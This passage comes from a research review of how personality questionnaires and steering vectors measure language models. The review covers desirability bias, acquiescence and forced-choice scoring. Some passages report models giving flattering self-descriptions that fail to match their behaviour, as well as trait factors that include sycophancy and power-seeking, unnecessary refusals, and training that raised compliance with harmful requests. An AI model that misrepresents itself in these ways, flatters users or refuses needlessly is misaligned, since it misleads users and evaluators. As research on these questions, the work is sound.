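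| | Anxiety: separate | Anxiety: together | Depression: separate | Depression: together | Alcohol: separate | Alcohol: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 | 7.7 | 17.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| o1-mini | 14.1 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 13.1 | 10.3 |
| o1 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 7.2 |

Lifestyle scores, on which higher is healthier, rose by 8 to 14 points out of 100. Answers became significantly healthier in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o's answers hardly changed and GPT-4o mini's indicated more drinking.

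The ranking of the models changed too. GPT-4o mini had the highest depression score of the four when the items came separately, and the lowest when they came together. The shift also varied by topic, and o1 shifted least on anxiety and depression but most on alcohol. O'Malley concludes that no single adjustment could correct the shift. Subtracting one "favourability" score per model from all its trait scores would not have worked here.

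Explanations other than social desirability are possible. O'Malley suggests that a longer prompt may encourage a more clinical tone, or that isolated items may draw answers near the middle of the scale, though the alcohol scores don't fit the second idea. The complete questionnaire may also have helped the models give typical answers, since the prompt asked for a random member of the public. All 14 significant shifts brought the models closer to the published averages for the general population, which are about 3 for both anxiety and depression, 3.8 for alcohol and 73.9 for lifestyle. GPT-4o mini's rise in reported drinking also brought it slightly closer to the average.

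That explanation does not work as well for GPT-4's personality scores. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives human averages of 3.55 for conscientiousness, 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism, on a different questionnaire that also uses a 1 to 5 scale. When given twenty statements at a time, GPT-4 scored well above the human averages for conscientiousness and agreeableness and well below the average for neuroticism, which are all differences in the favourable direction.

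### Fifty characters and two instructions

An experimenter can also tell a model directly to make a good impression, as psychologists do with people when they study faking. Okada and colleagues did this with nine models, three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. To know the right answers, they had every model play the same 50 fictional characters, whose Big Five levels they had drawn at random. The prompt described each character in five sentences of adjectives, one per trait, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to indicate the level. It then told the model to answer as this person would.

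Each model completed the questionnaire four times per character, in two formats under each of two instructions. One instruction was to be as honest as possible, and the other was to give "a really good impression of yourself". In one format, the model rated 60 statements individually from 1 to 7. In the other, it compared the same statements in 30 pairs, also from 1 to 7, where 1 meant "LEFT statement describes me much more accurately", 4 meant "About the same", and 7 meant that the right statement was much more accurate. Each pair combined two statements about different traits. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the nine models tested, had rated the paired statements almost equally desirable.

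Even in the honest condition, models were told at the start that this was a personality questionnaire. In the earlier experiment, that was enough to make GPT-4's answers more favourable. The difference between Okada's two conditions therefore measures how much more favourably a model answers when told to impress, and could miss a slant already present in the honest answers.

### How Thurstonian scoring works

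Counting which statements a model prefers would only show which traits are strongest within its own profile. *Thurstonian scoring*, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, tries to recover the level of each trait from the comparisons. It assumes that every statement has a hidden *utility*, which is higher the better the statement fits the respondent:

utility = a × trait level

Here a is the strength of the link between statement and trait, and it is negative for reverse-keyed statements. The answer to a pair depends on the difference between the two utilities:

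comparison = (utility of right statement − utility of left statement) / √2

One pair sets "Do things according to a plan" against "Have a vivid imagination", both with a desirability of 7.93. Suppose a is 1 for both, and a character is 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness and 0.5 below average in openness. With the plan on the left, the comparison is (−0.5 − 1.5) / √2, or about −1.41. A set of cut-off points turns this number into probabilities for the seven answers. With evenly spaced cut-offs from −2.5 to 2.5 (invented, like the other figures in this example), the character prefers the plan 71% of the time, prefers imagination 13%, and answers "About the same" the rest of the time.

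Now suppose the instruction to impress raises both traits by one standard deviation. The comparison becomes (0.5 − 2.5) / √2, which is still −1.41, so the answers don't change. If the character rated the plan statement by itself, with the same cut-offs, the chance of an answer of 5 or more would rise from 73% to 88%. But matching does not remove all of the instruction's effect. If a were 1.2 for the plan and 0.8 for imagination, the same rise in both traits would tilt the choice slightly towards the plan.

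Scoring estimates the trait levels that best explain the answers. A single choice between planning and imagination is evidence only about conscientiousness relative to openness. But the questionnaire contains three pairs for each of the ten combinations of two traits, so the full set of choices shows in fair detail which traits are high relative to others.

The general level of the profile is much harder to recover. Okada and colleagues argue that Thurstonian scoring makes respondents comparable in a way simple counts do not, and they required at least 40% of the pairs to combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one. Twelve pairs do, but all twelve involve neuroticism, the one trait whose low end is desirable. For example, one pair combines "Have a good word for everyone", forward-keyed for agreeableness, with "Am not easily bothered by things", reverse-keyed for neuroticism,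 and both statements describe the respondent favorably.

If one scores neuroticism as emotional stability, none of the 30 pairs sets the good end of one trait against the bad end of another. Close matching for desirability almost guarantees this. A character who is somewhat better than another on all five traits could therefore give nearly the same answers as the other, and only differences in *a* between statements would help tell them apart. The dream-job study of human respondents had the same conflict between matching statements and measuring a person's overall level.

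### What happened to the scores

To measure the effect of the instruction on one trait, Okada and colleagues subtracted each character's honest score from its score under the instruction to impress. They then divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the 50 shifts:

effect size = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

The sign for neuroticism is reversed, so a positive effect always means a shift towards desirability. The effect is the average shift divided by the standard deviation, so an average shift of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives an effect of 1.5, while an average shift of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an effect of 2. The measure therefore depends on how uniform a shift is as well as how big it is, and it can't be read as a distance on the trait scale.

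Testing nine models on five traits gave 45 effects for each format. With single ratings, all 45 were positive and significant at the 1% level after correction for the number of tests, but with matched pairs only 4 were significant. The effects on single ratings were about as large as those in studies of people instructed to fake their answers, although those studies used a variety of questionnaires.

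The other 41 effects may not be zero, because with 50 characters and a correction for so many tests, an effect must reach roughly 0.5 to be significant. Okada and colleagues regard only effects up to 0.2 as negligible. They report that some models still presented themselves noticeably better in the paired format. Larger models did not consistently do better or worse than smaller ones from the same company.

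A questionnaire that gave every character the same score would show no faking, so Okada and colleagues also checked whether the scores still matched the assigned profiles. They did, but less closely than with single ratings. For most models, the correlation between assigned and recovered levels in the paired format was at least .50, which Okada and colleagues call acceptable; they call .70 strong. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of .50 puts two randomly chosen characters in the right order on a trait about two times out of three, and one of .70 about three times out of four. These correlations are high enough to show that the paired format still measures the traits, but a comparison of two individual profiles would often be wrong.

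The comparison put the paired format at a slight disadvantage, because 30 choices provide half as many answers as 60 ratings. By the standard formula for shortening a test, if 60 ratings recovered a trait with a correlation of .90, the correlation for 30 ratings would be about .83. The number of answers might therefore explain a small loss but not a fall to .50. Okada and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with equal numbers of answers.

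The characters may account for more of the loss. To make them realistic, the researchers drew their profiles using the correlations found among human traits, such as .43 between agreeableness and conscientiousness and −.43 between conscientiousness and neuroticism. As a result, some characters are more desirable overall than others. These correlations imply that about 45% of the variation between profiles lies along a single line from low on every desirable trait to high on every desirable trait, compared with 20% if the traits were unrelated. The matched pairs are least sensitive to this kind of difference.

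Differences between assigned characters thus largely survive matching, which is encouraging for anyone checking whether a tutor or a game character has the personality its designers intended. This doesn't show that differences between the models' own traits would also survive, because the researchers had put the differences that the questionnaire recovered into the prompt as adjectives. All nine models also played the same 50 characters, so a higher average for Claude than for GPT-5 would mainly reflect how each plays them. Comparing default traits would require removing the characters, which would leave only nine profiles and no assigned levels to check them against.

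The pairs are not balanced sets either, because they compare planning with imagination and not with its own opposite. A pair within one trait could set "Do things according to a plan" against "Adapt easily when plans change", and a second pair could offer an unflattering version of each. In such a pair the right-hand statement is reverse-keyed for conscientiousness. With both links at a strength of 1, the comparison becomes

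(−conscientiousness − conscientiousness) / √2 = −1.41 × conscientiousness

so it depends on the level of the trait itself. That works only if the two statements really are equally desirable and really do describe opposite conduct.

### Forced choice without an assigned character

An earlier comparison, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), did ask models about themselves. Six models rated the 120 statements of another IPIP questionnaire one at a time and also ranked them in blocks of three. The prompts asked how similar each statement was to the model's "nature as an AI". The statements in each block were about different traits, and the researchers averaged the results over all six possible orders. They repeated this with five different groupings of the statements.

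The ratings and rankings gave broadly the same profile, with high conscientiousness and agreeableness, moderate openness, and lower neuroticism and extraversion. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal in the ratings, but conscientiousness was clearly higher in the rankings for most models. Extraversion also trailed by much more in the rankings.

Li, Shi and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures differences between models better, but the scoring makes this hard to judge. A forward-keyed statement earned 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. If a model consistently treats one statement as slightly more apt than another, the result is a full point of difference, so ranking can exaggerate small gaps between traits. At least one gap between models became smaller, since GPT-3.5-turbo stood apart from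 the others in the ratings but looked much more like them in the rankings.

The matching was also looser than in the later experiment, since statements in a block could differ by up to 2 points on a 1 to 10 desirability scale. The study had no condition in which models were asked to look good, so it can't show how much socially desirable responding the format removed.

The rankings appeared more consistent than the ratings, but the consistency index measures something different in each format. On a scale from 0 to 1, the six models scored between .78 and .93 for the rankings, and five of them scored below .80 for the ratings. For rankings, the index measures how often two statements keep their relative positions when the order of presentation changes, and even a model that ranked at random would average about .66. For ratings, it measures how closely forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items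 agree about a trait. Llama-3.1-8B scored .33 on the ratings, which means the two kinds of item differed by an average of 4.7 points out of a possible 6, so the model must have given much the same answer to statements with opposite meanings. This is a serious problem for the ratings, but it is separate from social desirability.

The low extraversion scores go against the general pattern of favourable answers. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that a lower score is more accurate because models have no social needs. A model could also rank statements about parties and friends last simply because they have little to do with the "nature as an AI" that the prompt mentioned.

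Ordinary ratings of some newer models fit the same pattern. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, average conscientiousness rose from 4.06 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 4.69 for GPT-5, while extraversion fell from 3.78 to 3.10. A general tendency to answer more favourably would have raised both. However, the items were not matched for desirability. If extraversion is less desirable in an assistant than in a person, both changes could still reflect answers that suit an assistant.

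### Balanced adjectives

No published questionnaire study of language models appears to have asked them to rate balanced sets of adjectives, but the necessary words are already in use. *LMLPA* (2024), which presents a personality assessment for language models, lists 50 two-ended adjective scales. They include rash–cautious under conscientiousness and timid–bold under extraversion, both of which are confounded. They also include extravagant–thrifty under conscientiousness and stingy–generous under agreeableness. Together these four scales contain every word of two balanced sets.

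A researcher who had models rate themselves on these scales could therefore calculate both descriptive contrasts without adding any items. Conventional scoring would hide these contrasts. A model that prefers restraint would score higher on two conscientiousness scales and lower on one extraversion scale and one agreeableness scale, so one descriptive preference would look like changes in three traits.

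*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. In it, 22 models placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 between 464 pairs of opposites, one pair per request. Many pairs, such as competent–incompetent and cruel–kind, have an obvious right answer, but some, such as brave–careful and intuitive–analytical, don't because both ends are more or less compliments.

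The purpose was to compare the models with 2,000 fictional characters whom members of the public had rated on the same pairs. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI resembled characters such as Data from *Star Trek* and Janet from *The Good Place*, while the open-source models gave noisier and more contradictory descriptions of themselves. Two of the three main dimensions run from Fool to Hero and from Angel to Demon, so a model's resemblance to Data partly reflects how favorably the two were rated.

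The answers to brave–careful alone would be more useful here, but a balanced set would also include an unflattering pair such as cowardly–reckless. Without that pair, we can't tell whether the model tends towards caution in general or only picks one compliment over the other.

The two compliments also may not be equal for an assistant. Prama and colleagues had two people match statements in the developers' public documents to the 464 pairs. For both Google and OpenAI, carefulness was among the three characteristics mentioned most, with passages about asking for human confirmation and keeping humans in control. A model from either company that describes itself as careful rather than brave may be giving the answer its developer would prefer.

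## Comparisons of many models across questionnaires

When one model scores higher than another on a questionnaire, the cause may be a trait, a preference for answers that make it look good, or a habit of agreeing. Two models are too few to show which of these usually explains the differences between models. Several research groups have therefore given questionnaires to dozens of models and treated each model as one respondent, as a psychologist would treat a person.

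### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues collected 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, well-being and other subjects. For each questionnaire, they gave each model one score, a weighted sum of its answers. They derived the weights from the models' answers rather than the official scoring keys, so that the score captured the main way the models differed on that questionnaire. They then looked for components shared by the 45 scores.

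The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in these scores, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. Thirty-two of the 45 scores correlated above .50 in absolute value with the first component, including those for empathy (.95), general personality (.93) and socially desirable responding (.91). Models from the same company could be far apart on this component. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of any model, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

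To interpret the component, the researchers calculated how strongly the answers to each item correlated with it across models. Three psychology students, who saw none of the models' answers, rated 300 items on six properties, and 289 of those items had a usable correlation. One property was inner-life content, or how much a statement concerns feelings, sensations or other experience. The last column below comes from a regression that used all six ratings together.

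| Property of the item | Correlation with the item's link to the component | Coefficient in the joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability | −.385 | −.406 |
| Inner-life content | .225 | .233 |
| Valence (pleasantness) | −.316 | .033 |
| Observable behaviour | −.227 | −.093 |
| Beliefs about the world | −.052 | .036 |
| Dependence on human circumstances | −.031 | −.011 |

Only the first two coefficients differ reliably from zero. When two items match on the other five properties but one is a standard deviation more desirable, the more desirable item's link to the component is about 0.4 standard deviations lower. Models at the high end of the component therefore tend to accept unflattering statements and statements about inner life, while models at the low end tend to reject both. Pleasantness added almost nothing once desirability was in the regression.

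Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variance across items in their links to the component. This figure measures how well a statement's content predicts whether it goes with the component. It does not mean that desirability and inner life account for 22.1% of the differences between models or of the first component.

The regression on item content also cannot detect a general tendency to agree with statements, however large that tendency is. If the models differed only in how readily they agree with any statement, every item would have roughly the same link to the component, leaving little variation between items for the ratings to explain.

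In the American and German adjective studies, a word's desirability correlated between .93 and .97 with its loading on the first factor. Here the correlation is .385, ignoring the sign, so the main component among language models looks much less purely evaluative than the main factor among people. The comparison is rough, because these questionnaires also cover symptoms and political attitudes, and because single answers are noisy. When the same item appeared twice in a questionnaire, the two answers matched only 70.5% of the time.

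A scoring detail may also have lowered the figure. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative links, including "I often act on the spur of the moment", come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire. Its published answer scale runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the researchers kept that scale without reversing the numbers, models at the high end were agreeing with these statements, and any BIS/BAS items among the 289 in the regression had links with the wrong sign.

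Plisiecki and colleagues provide further evidence about inner life. When they told the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models fell by about 61%. A score that gave the most weight to the items with the largest drops in disagreement correlated at .864 with the component. However, those items include "Is curious about many different things" and "Is persistent, works until the task is finished", which are flattering and have little to do with feelings.

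Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) approached the same question through missing answers in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. The models gave no valid answer to 27% of the items on emotional stability and 25% of those on extraversion, compared with less than 4% of those on dominance and moral disengagement. Reluctance to claim feelings or a social life would produce this pattern, although refusals and formatting errors also count as missing answers. The share of missing answers ranged from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

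A balanced set of statements could separate the two parts of the component by crossing inner life with evaluation. For example, it could include "I feel deep gratitude", "I feel bitter resentment", "I finish what I start" and "I leave work half done". Scores on the first two statements minus scores on the last two would measure readiness to claim an inner life, with favourability held roughly constant. Scores on the two favourable statements minus scores on the two unfavourable ones would measure favourability. A general tendency to agree would cancel out of both measures.

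### Agreement or trait

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured the tendency that a regression on item content would miss. They gave 56 models 29 instruments that large human samples had already completed. Five were the Big Five scales of a 300-item IPIP questionnaire, and the other 24 were questionnaires and tasks about risk taking. They describe a single answer like this:

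answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale and θ is the respondent's trait level. The keying k is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The *response bias* b shifts every answer in the same direction, regardless of the item's content. A positive b is acquiescence, and a negative b is a tendency to disagree.

Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves each respondent with two averages:

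forward average F = θ + b

reverse average R = 2m − θ + b

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A model with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both. Trait differences between models therefore move F and R in opposite directions, while bias differences move them together. In the covariance of F and R, the terms that mix trait and bias cancel:

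covariance of F and R = variance of b − variance of θ

A negative correlation between the two averages means that the respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias. If trait and bias are also unrelated, F and R each have a variance equal to the two variances added together. Dividing by that sum turns the covariance into a correlation, and rearranging gives

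bias share = (1 + correlation of F and R) / 2

These are the correlations for 20,993 people and the 56 models:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | .73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | .64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | .81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | .61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | .68 |

For neuroticism, the formula gives a bias share of 9% in people and 84% in models. Across the five traits, the share is 9 to 16% in people and 81 to 90% in models. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number to every item only lowers the models' range to about 78 to 87%. The correlations also hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items that contained negations, so negated sentences don't explain the models' high share either.

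The same reasoning shows why a questionnaire can seem reliable when it measures no trait. After the usual recoding of reverse-keyed items, the covariance between two items is trait variance plus bias variance if their keying is the same, and trait variance minus bias variance if it is opposite. If every item is forward-keyed, bias therefore raises the covariance of every pair and makes the scale seem reliable. In a long scale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the two kinds of pair are almost equally common, so bias nearly cancels and the average covariance is close to the trait variance.

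Meyer and colleagues use *response orthogonality* to mean the proportion of items on which trait and bias have opposite effects on the response. In models, the average correlation between items was .61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items and close to zero on balanced ones. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −.95 in models and −.41 in people.

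The result also held when models chose between lotteries. In these tasks, the equivalent of balanced keying is to label the risky option "A" in some problems and "B" in others. Many models chose by label or position rather than by level of risk, so replacing a questionnaire with a choice task doesn't by itself solve the problem.

### Desirability on the trait side

Balanced keying removes agreement but leaves desirability in, because a reverse-keyed item is usually also the opposite of its partner in desirability. Suppose a respondent adds an amount s to each flattering answer on a desirable trait and subtracts s from each unflattering one. Then

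F = θ + s + b

R = 2m − θ − s + b

Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait as m plus half the difference between F and R, which here comes to θ + s. This removes the effect of agreement but leaves the trait estimate confounded with flattery. They acknowledge that social desirability appears in their analysis as trait variance.

The invented models A and C from the earlier example of a balanced set both rated "cautious" 6 and "rash" 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. If "cautious" is the forward-keyed item and "rash" the reverse-keyed one, both models get a trait estimate of 6.5 and a bias of −0.5, although A's score comes mostly from favourable answers and C's mostly from caution.

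The trait share among the models was only 10 to 19%, and it includes any differences in how favourably the models described themselves, because desirability counts as trait variance. Unless those differences happened to offset real trait differences, favourability cannot have been the main difference between these 56 models on the Big Five. The models may still all share a favourable slant, since a slant common to every model produces no variance between them.

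Some differences between models remain after response bias is removed. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) split models' ratings of words on 14 properties, such as morality and pleasantness, into three parts: what the models agreed on, each model's general lean towards one end of the scale, and its reactions to particular words. The last part made up 4.8 to 34.0% of the variance, but it may include evaluation too. A model that rates good words unusually high and bad words unusually low has no general lean, so its exaggeration would count as a reaction to particular words.

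### Whether the two studies conflict

Plisiecki and colleagues emphasise inner life and desirability, while Meyer and colleagues find mostly a bias unrelated to content. The studies differ in three ways that could explain this contrast.

The first is the choice of models. Meyer and colleagues used 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, and reported a median size of 7.5 billion parameters. Only one of Plisiecki's 50 models has a name that indicates a size below 20 billion. Size alone may not matter much, because bias fell only slightly with size among the open models. The proprietary models were less biased, but their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively. A panel with more proprietary models should show less response bias, so item content could have more influence on the answers.

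Both groups presented each item in a separate conversation, but their prompts differed. Plisiecki's began by announcing a psychometric questionnaire, while Meyer and colleagues told the model to act as a respondent and give one of the valid answers. Salecha and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 it was taking a personality survey made its answers more favourable. Meyer and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Plisiecki's models answered at a temperature of 1, and the added randomness would mostly add noise.

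Scoring probably matters most. Plisiecki and colleagues let the data determine the weights and did not separate forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items. If models differ greatly in how readily they agree, that difference will dominate the scores of many questionnaires and make them correlate. Some of the 47.1% may therefore be the bias that Meyer and colleagues found. That bias can't explain all of it, because agreement alone would not make an item's desirability predict its link to the component. Models at the high end also tended to reject "I usually remain calm without getting frustrated when things are not going smoothly", which they would have accepted if they were simply inclined to agree.

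The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Both groups have published their data, so someone could estimate each model's tendency to agree from the balanced questionnaires, subtract it from all 45, and extract the component again. If the component shrank but became more strongly related to desirability, the tendency to agree would have obscured an evaluative difference. Separating evaluation from description within a trait would still require items like "timid" and "bold".

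### Traits scored from behaviour

Factor analyses of what models write avoid the habit of agreeing with statements. In October 2026, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, reported one for three models. They used instructions, examples or further training to push each model towards one trait at a time. Another model then scored the answers of each variant on 24 traits, from 0 to 100. The factor analysis covered 19 traits and between 73 and 89 variants of each model. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance and were nearly the same in all three models:

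| Factor | Traits with the highest loadings |
|---|---|
| First | narcissism .86, claiming superintelligence .85, liking for risk .83, power-seeking .81, sycophancy .73 |
| Second | agreeableness .88, care for the user .83, punitiveness −.68 |
| Third | honesty and humility .92, cooperation .78, rule-based ethics .75 |

The first factor isn't a general evaluation factor like the one in the adjective studies, although most of the traits that mark it are undesirable. A general evaluation factor would have kindness and honesty at its other end, but here they mark the second and third factors. Training for a desirable trait also sometimes strengthened undesirable ones. For example, training models to be cooperative made them more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

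This is weaker evidence against a general evaluative factor than it seems. Hunter and colleagues used varimax rotation, which spreads shared variance over several uncorrelated factors, so a large general factor would be hard to see. The unrotated solution would be more informative. They had also removed test questions whose answers differed too much on traits other than the intended one. That makes sense if each test is meant to measure one trait, but it would also remove questions that elicit generally good or generally bad answers.

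The first factor could instead be partly descriptive. Narcissism, power-seeking and a liking for risk are all forms of assertiveness, though sycophancy fits less well. The battery has no clearly favourable form of assertiveness, such as courage, and no unfavourable form of restraint, such as timidity. The factor would be mainly about assertiveness if courage loaded on the same side as narcissism, and mainly evaluative if courage loaded with the favourable traits and timidity with the unfavourable ones.

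Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, report something closer to a general factor of good behaviour. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure and acceptance of correction. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, with self-preservation as the main exception. A model that describes itself favourably on every trait could therefore sometimes be accurate.

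However, the scores on every scale were evaluative, because a judge model gave each performance 1 to 5 points according to lists of desired and problematic conduct. The judge's scores correlated .84 with those of human raters, but the judge and the raters rarely picked the same faults (an agreement of .11 on a scale from 0 to 1). Petrova and Burden suggest that ambiguous criteria or the rating interface may explain the low agreement. This pattern would also arise if judges formed a general impression first and looked for reasons afterwards, which would make different behaviours seem more closely related than they are.

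### Questionnaire scores and generated text

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared models' questionnaire profiles with the replies the models were likely to write. They used 104 real questions and requests for advice, each with five ready-made replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, and these ratings linked many of the replies to values or Big Five traits. For eight open models, the researchers calculated the probability of each reply and ranked the traits by how probable the replies linked to them were.

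Two questionnaires on the same traits ranked them similarly, with average correlations of .74 for values and .77 for the Big Five. The correlations between questionnaires and reply probabilities were only .28 and .31 for values, and .11 and .26 for the Big Five. The results for values are more dependable, because a ranking of only five traits is very unstable and the correlations for single models ranged from −.80 to .90. The replies did carry some relevant information, since people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with.

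Song and colleagues think models detect what a questionnaire item measures and give the socially desirable answer. To test the first part, they rewrote 84 items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On a Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variance in a model's answers before the rewriting and 24% after.

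But the rewritten sentence also sounds less flattering than "talkative", and the researchers do not report desirability ratings for either version. The models may have become less consistent because they no longer recognised the trait, because the favourable answer was no longer obvious, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing obvious and disguised items for each trait, in favourable and unfavourable versions, and matching the obvious and disguised items on desirability.

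A comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggests that desirability influences questionnaire scores. After tuning, scores for prosocial values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons when measured by questionnaire, but in only 7 of 12 when measured from the replies the models were likely to give. Tuning made the models describe themselves more favourably without consistently changing their likely replies.

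These profiles rank traits within a model, so they do not show whether a model that scores higher than another also behaves differently. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this. Contreras wrote 300 items about conduct typical of assistants, such as unnecessary refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and found five factors in the answers of 25 models. Human raters then scored a sample of the models' responses to ordinary requests on the same five traits.

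| | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09. With 25 models, each estimate is imprecise, but human raters and model judges agreed much better with each other, so the behaviour was observable. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found, for 25 models and four traits, that self-reports often failed to predict how models ranked in behaviour, even though it derived its scenarios from the questionnaire statements.

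Responsiveness is a broad "good assistant" factor that draws on 11 of the 12 kinds of conduct Contreras started with. Self-reports of it correlated .53 with scores from model judges but only .18 with scores from people, a difference that was barely significant in a single test. If the difference is real, models that describe themselves and models that judge others may share an idea of what a good assistant is like. Agreement between them would then be poor evidence that a self-description is accurate. The same concern applies to the trait batteries above, which also rely on model judges.

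The low correlation for guardedness matters most for the example of caution, because raters could clearly tell which models were more guarded. Contreras suggests that training attaches approval to caution, and that models therefore call themselves careful regardless of how they behave. But Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. So for some models, the flattering self-description may be that they do not refuse too much.

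A balanced set would make these self-reports easier to interpret. Models could rate how careful, overcautious, forthcoming or reckless they are when a request might be risky, and people could rate the models' responses on the same four words. If the descriptive contrast in the self-reports matched the one in the human ratings, the self-reports would be accurate about caution, and the ordinary scale would have obscured this by mixing caution with approval. If the two contrasts still didn't match, desirability would not be the main reason for the gap. The self-reports and the responses would have to come from separate conversations. As *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out, a model may otherwise act consistently with its questionnaire answers only because they are still in its prompt.

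## Contrastive prompts and trait directions inside models

Trait directions come from a model's activations, so they don't depend on an answer scale or on the model's tendency to agree with every statement. They still contain evaluation, because the researcher has to name the trait in a prompt.

### How researchers extract a trait direction

Several research groups use a recipe from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, followed it to build a direction for each end of the Big Five traits, such as "dependable" and "careless". The steps are:

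1. A strong language model reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other suppresses it. The same model writes 40 questions that should bring the trait out, and a scoring guide.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers record its activations.
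3. The researchers subtract one side's average activations from the other's, at the layer, or stage of processing, where the resulting direction works best.
4. They test the direction on the other half of the questions by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes:

new activations = activations + α × trait direction

Another model then scores how strongly the answers show the trait, from 0 to 100. Adding the "careless" direction with α = 1 raised that score from 2.8 to 83.8.

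To see what evaluation in the prompts can do, let d be the change in activations that goes with holding back from risk, and e the change that goes with answering in an admirable way. As with ratings, cautious − rash is then d + e, and bold − timid is e − d. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are unrelated). If d and e are themselves unrelated, the cosine between these two contrasts is

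(|e|² − |d|²) / (|e|² + |d|²)

where |d| and |e| are the lengths. If e is twice as long as d, the cosine is .6, and caution and boldness look like much the same trait. If they are equally long, the cosine is 0 and the two look independent. In both cases the descriptions are exact opposites.

The directions for traits with unrelated descriptions, such as tidiness and kindness, would also overlap because both traits are desirable. If description and evaluation contribute equal lengths to each direction, the cosine between the two directions is .5. Feng and colleagues found a positive similarity between their "nervous" and "careless" directions, and suggest this is because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive. But both words are also criticisms, and that alone could produce the overlap.

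Models can represent evaluation. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that the main dimension of word meaning ran from bad to good in every model it examined. That result is about single words, so it doesn't show how much evaluation there is in a direction built from whole answers.

### Two axes in Qwen

In an earlier study, *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) recovered factors that correspond to the Big Five. They used the output probabilities that a pretrained Llama model assigned to 100 trait adjectives. Adjectives for different traits also correlated moderately.

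Geng and colleagues compared how traits relate to one another inside a model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, with how they relate in human ratings. The human data were ratings of 2,000 fictional characters by about 3.4 million anonymous volunteers. Two traits counted as close if characters who scored high on one also scored high on the other. From the model, the researchers extracted directions for 385 two-ended scales, and two traits counted as close if their directions correlated. Across all 73,920 pairs of scales, the human and model relations correlated at .765. Near-synonyms could inflate that figure, but the correlation was still .708 without the pairs that people treat as almost interchangeable.

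The first principal component of the 385 directions accounted for 37% of the variance, the second for 22%, and the third for less than 10%. Scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and vague–precise marked the first component, and warm–cold, cruel–kind and sunny–gloomy marked the second. Geng and colleagues point out that these two components resemble two axes that Seymour Rosenberg's group found in people's trait impressions in 1968, a social good–bad axis and an intellectual good–bad axis. Psychologists now usually call these axes warmth and competence, names that sound more descriptive than the trait words they cover. The word lists in *Artificial Impressions* (2025) contrast "kind" and "compassionate" with "unkind" and "evil" for warmth, and "brilliant" with "unintelligent" for competence.

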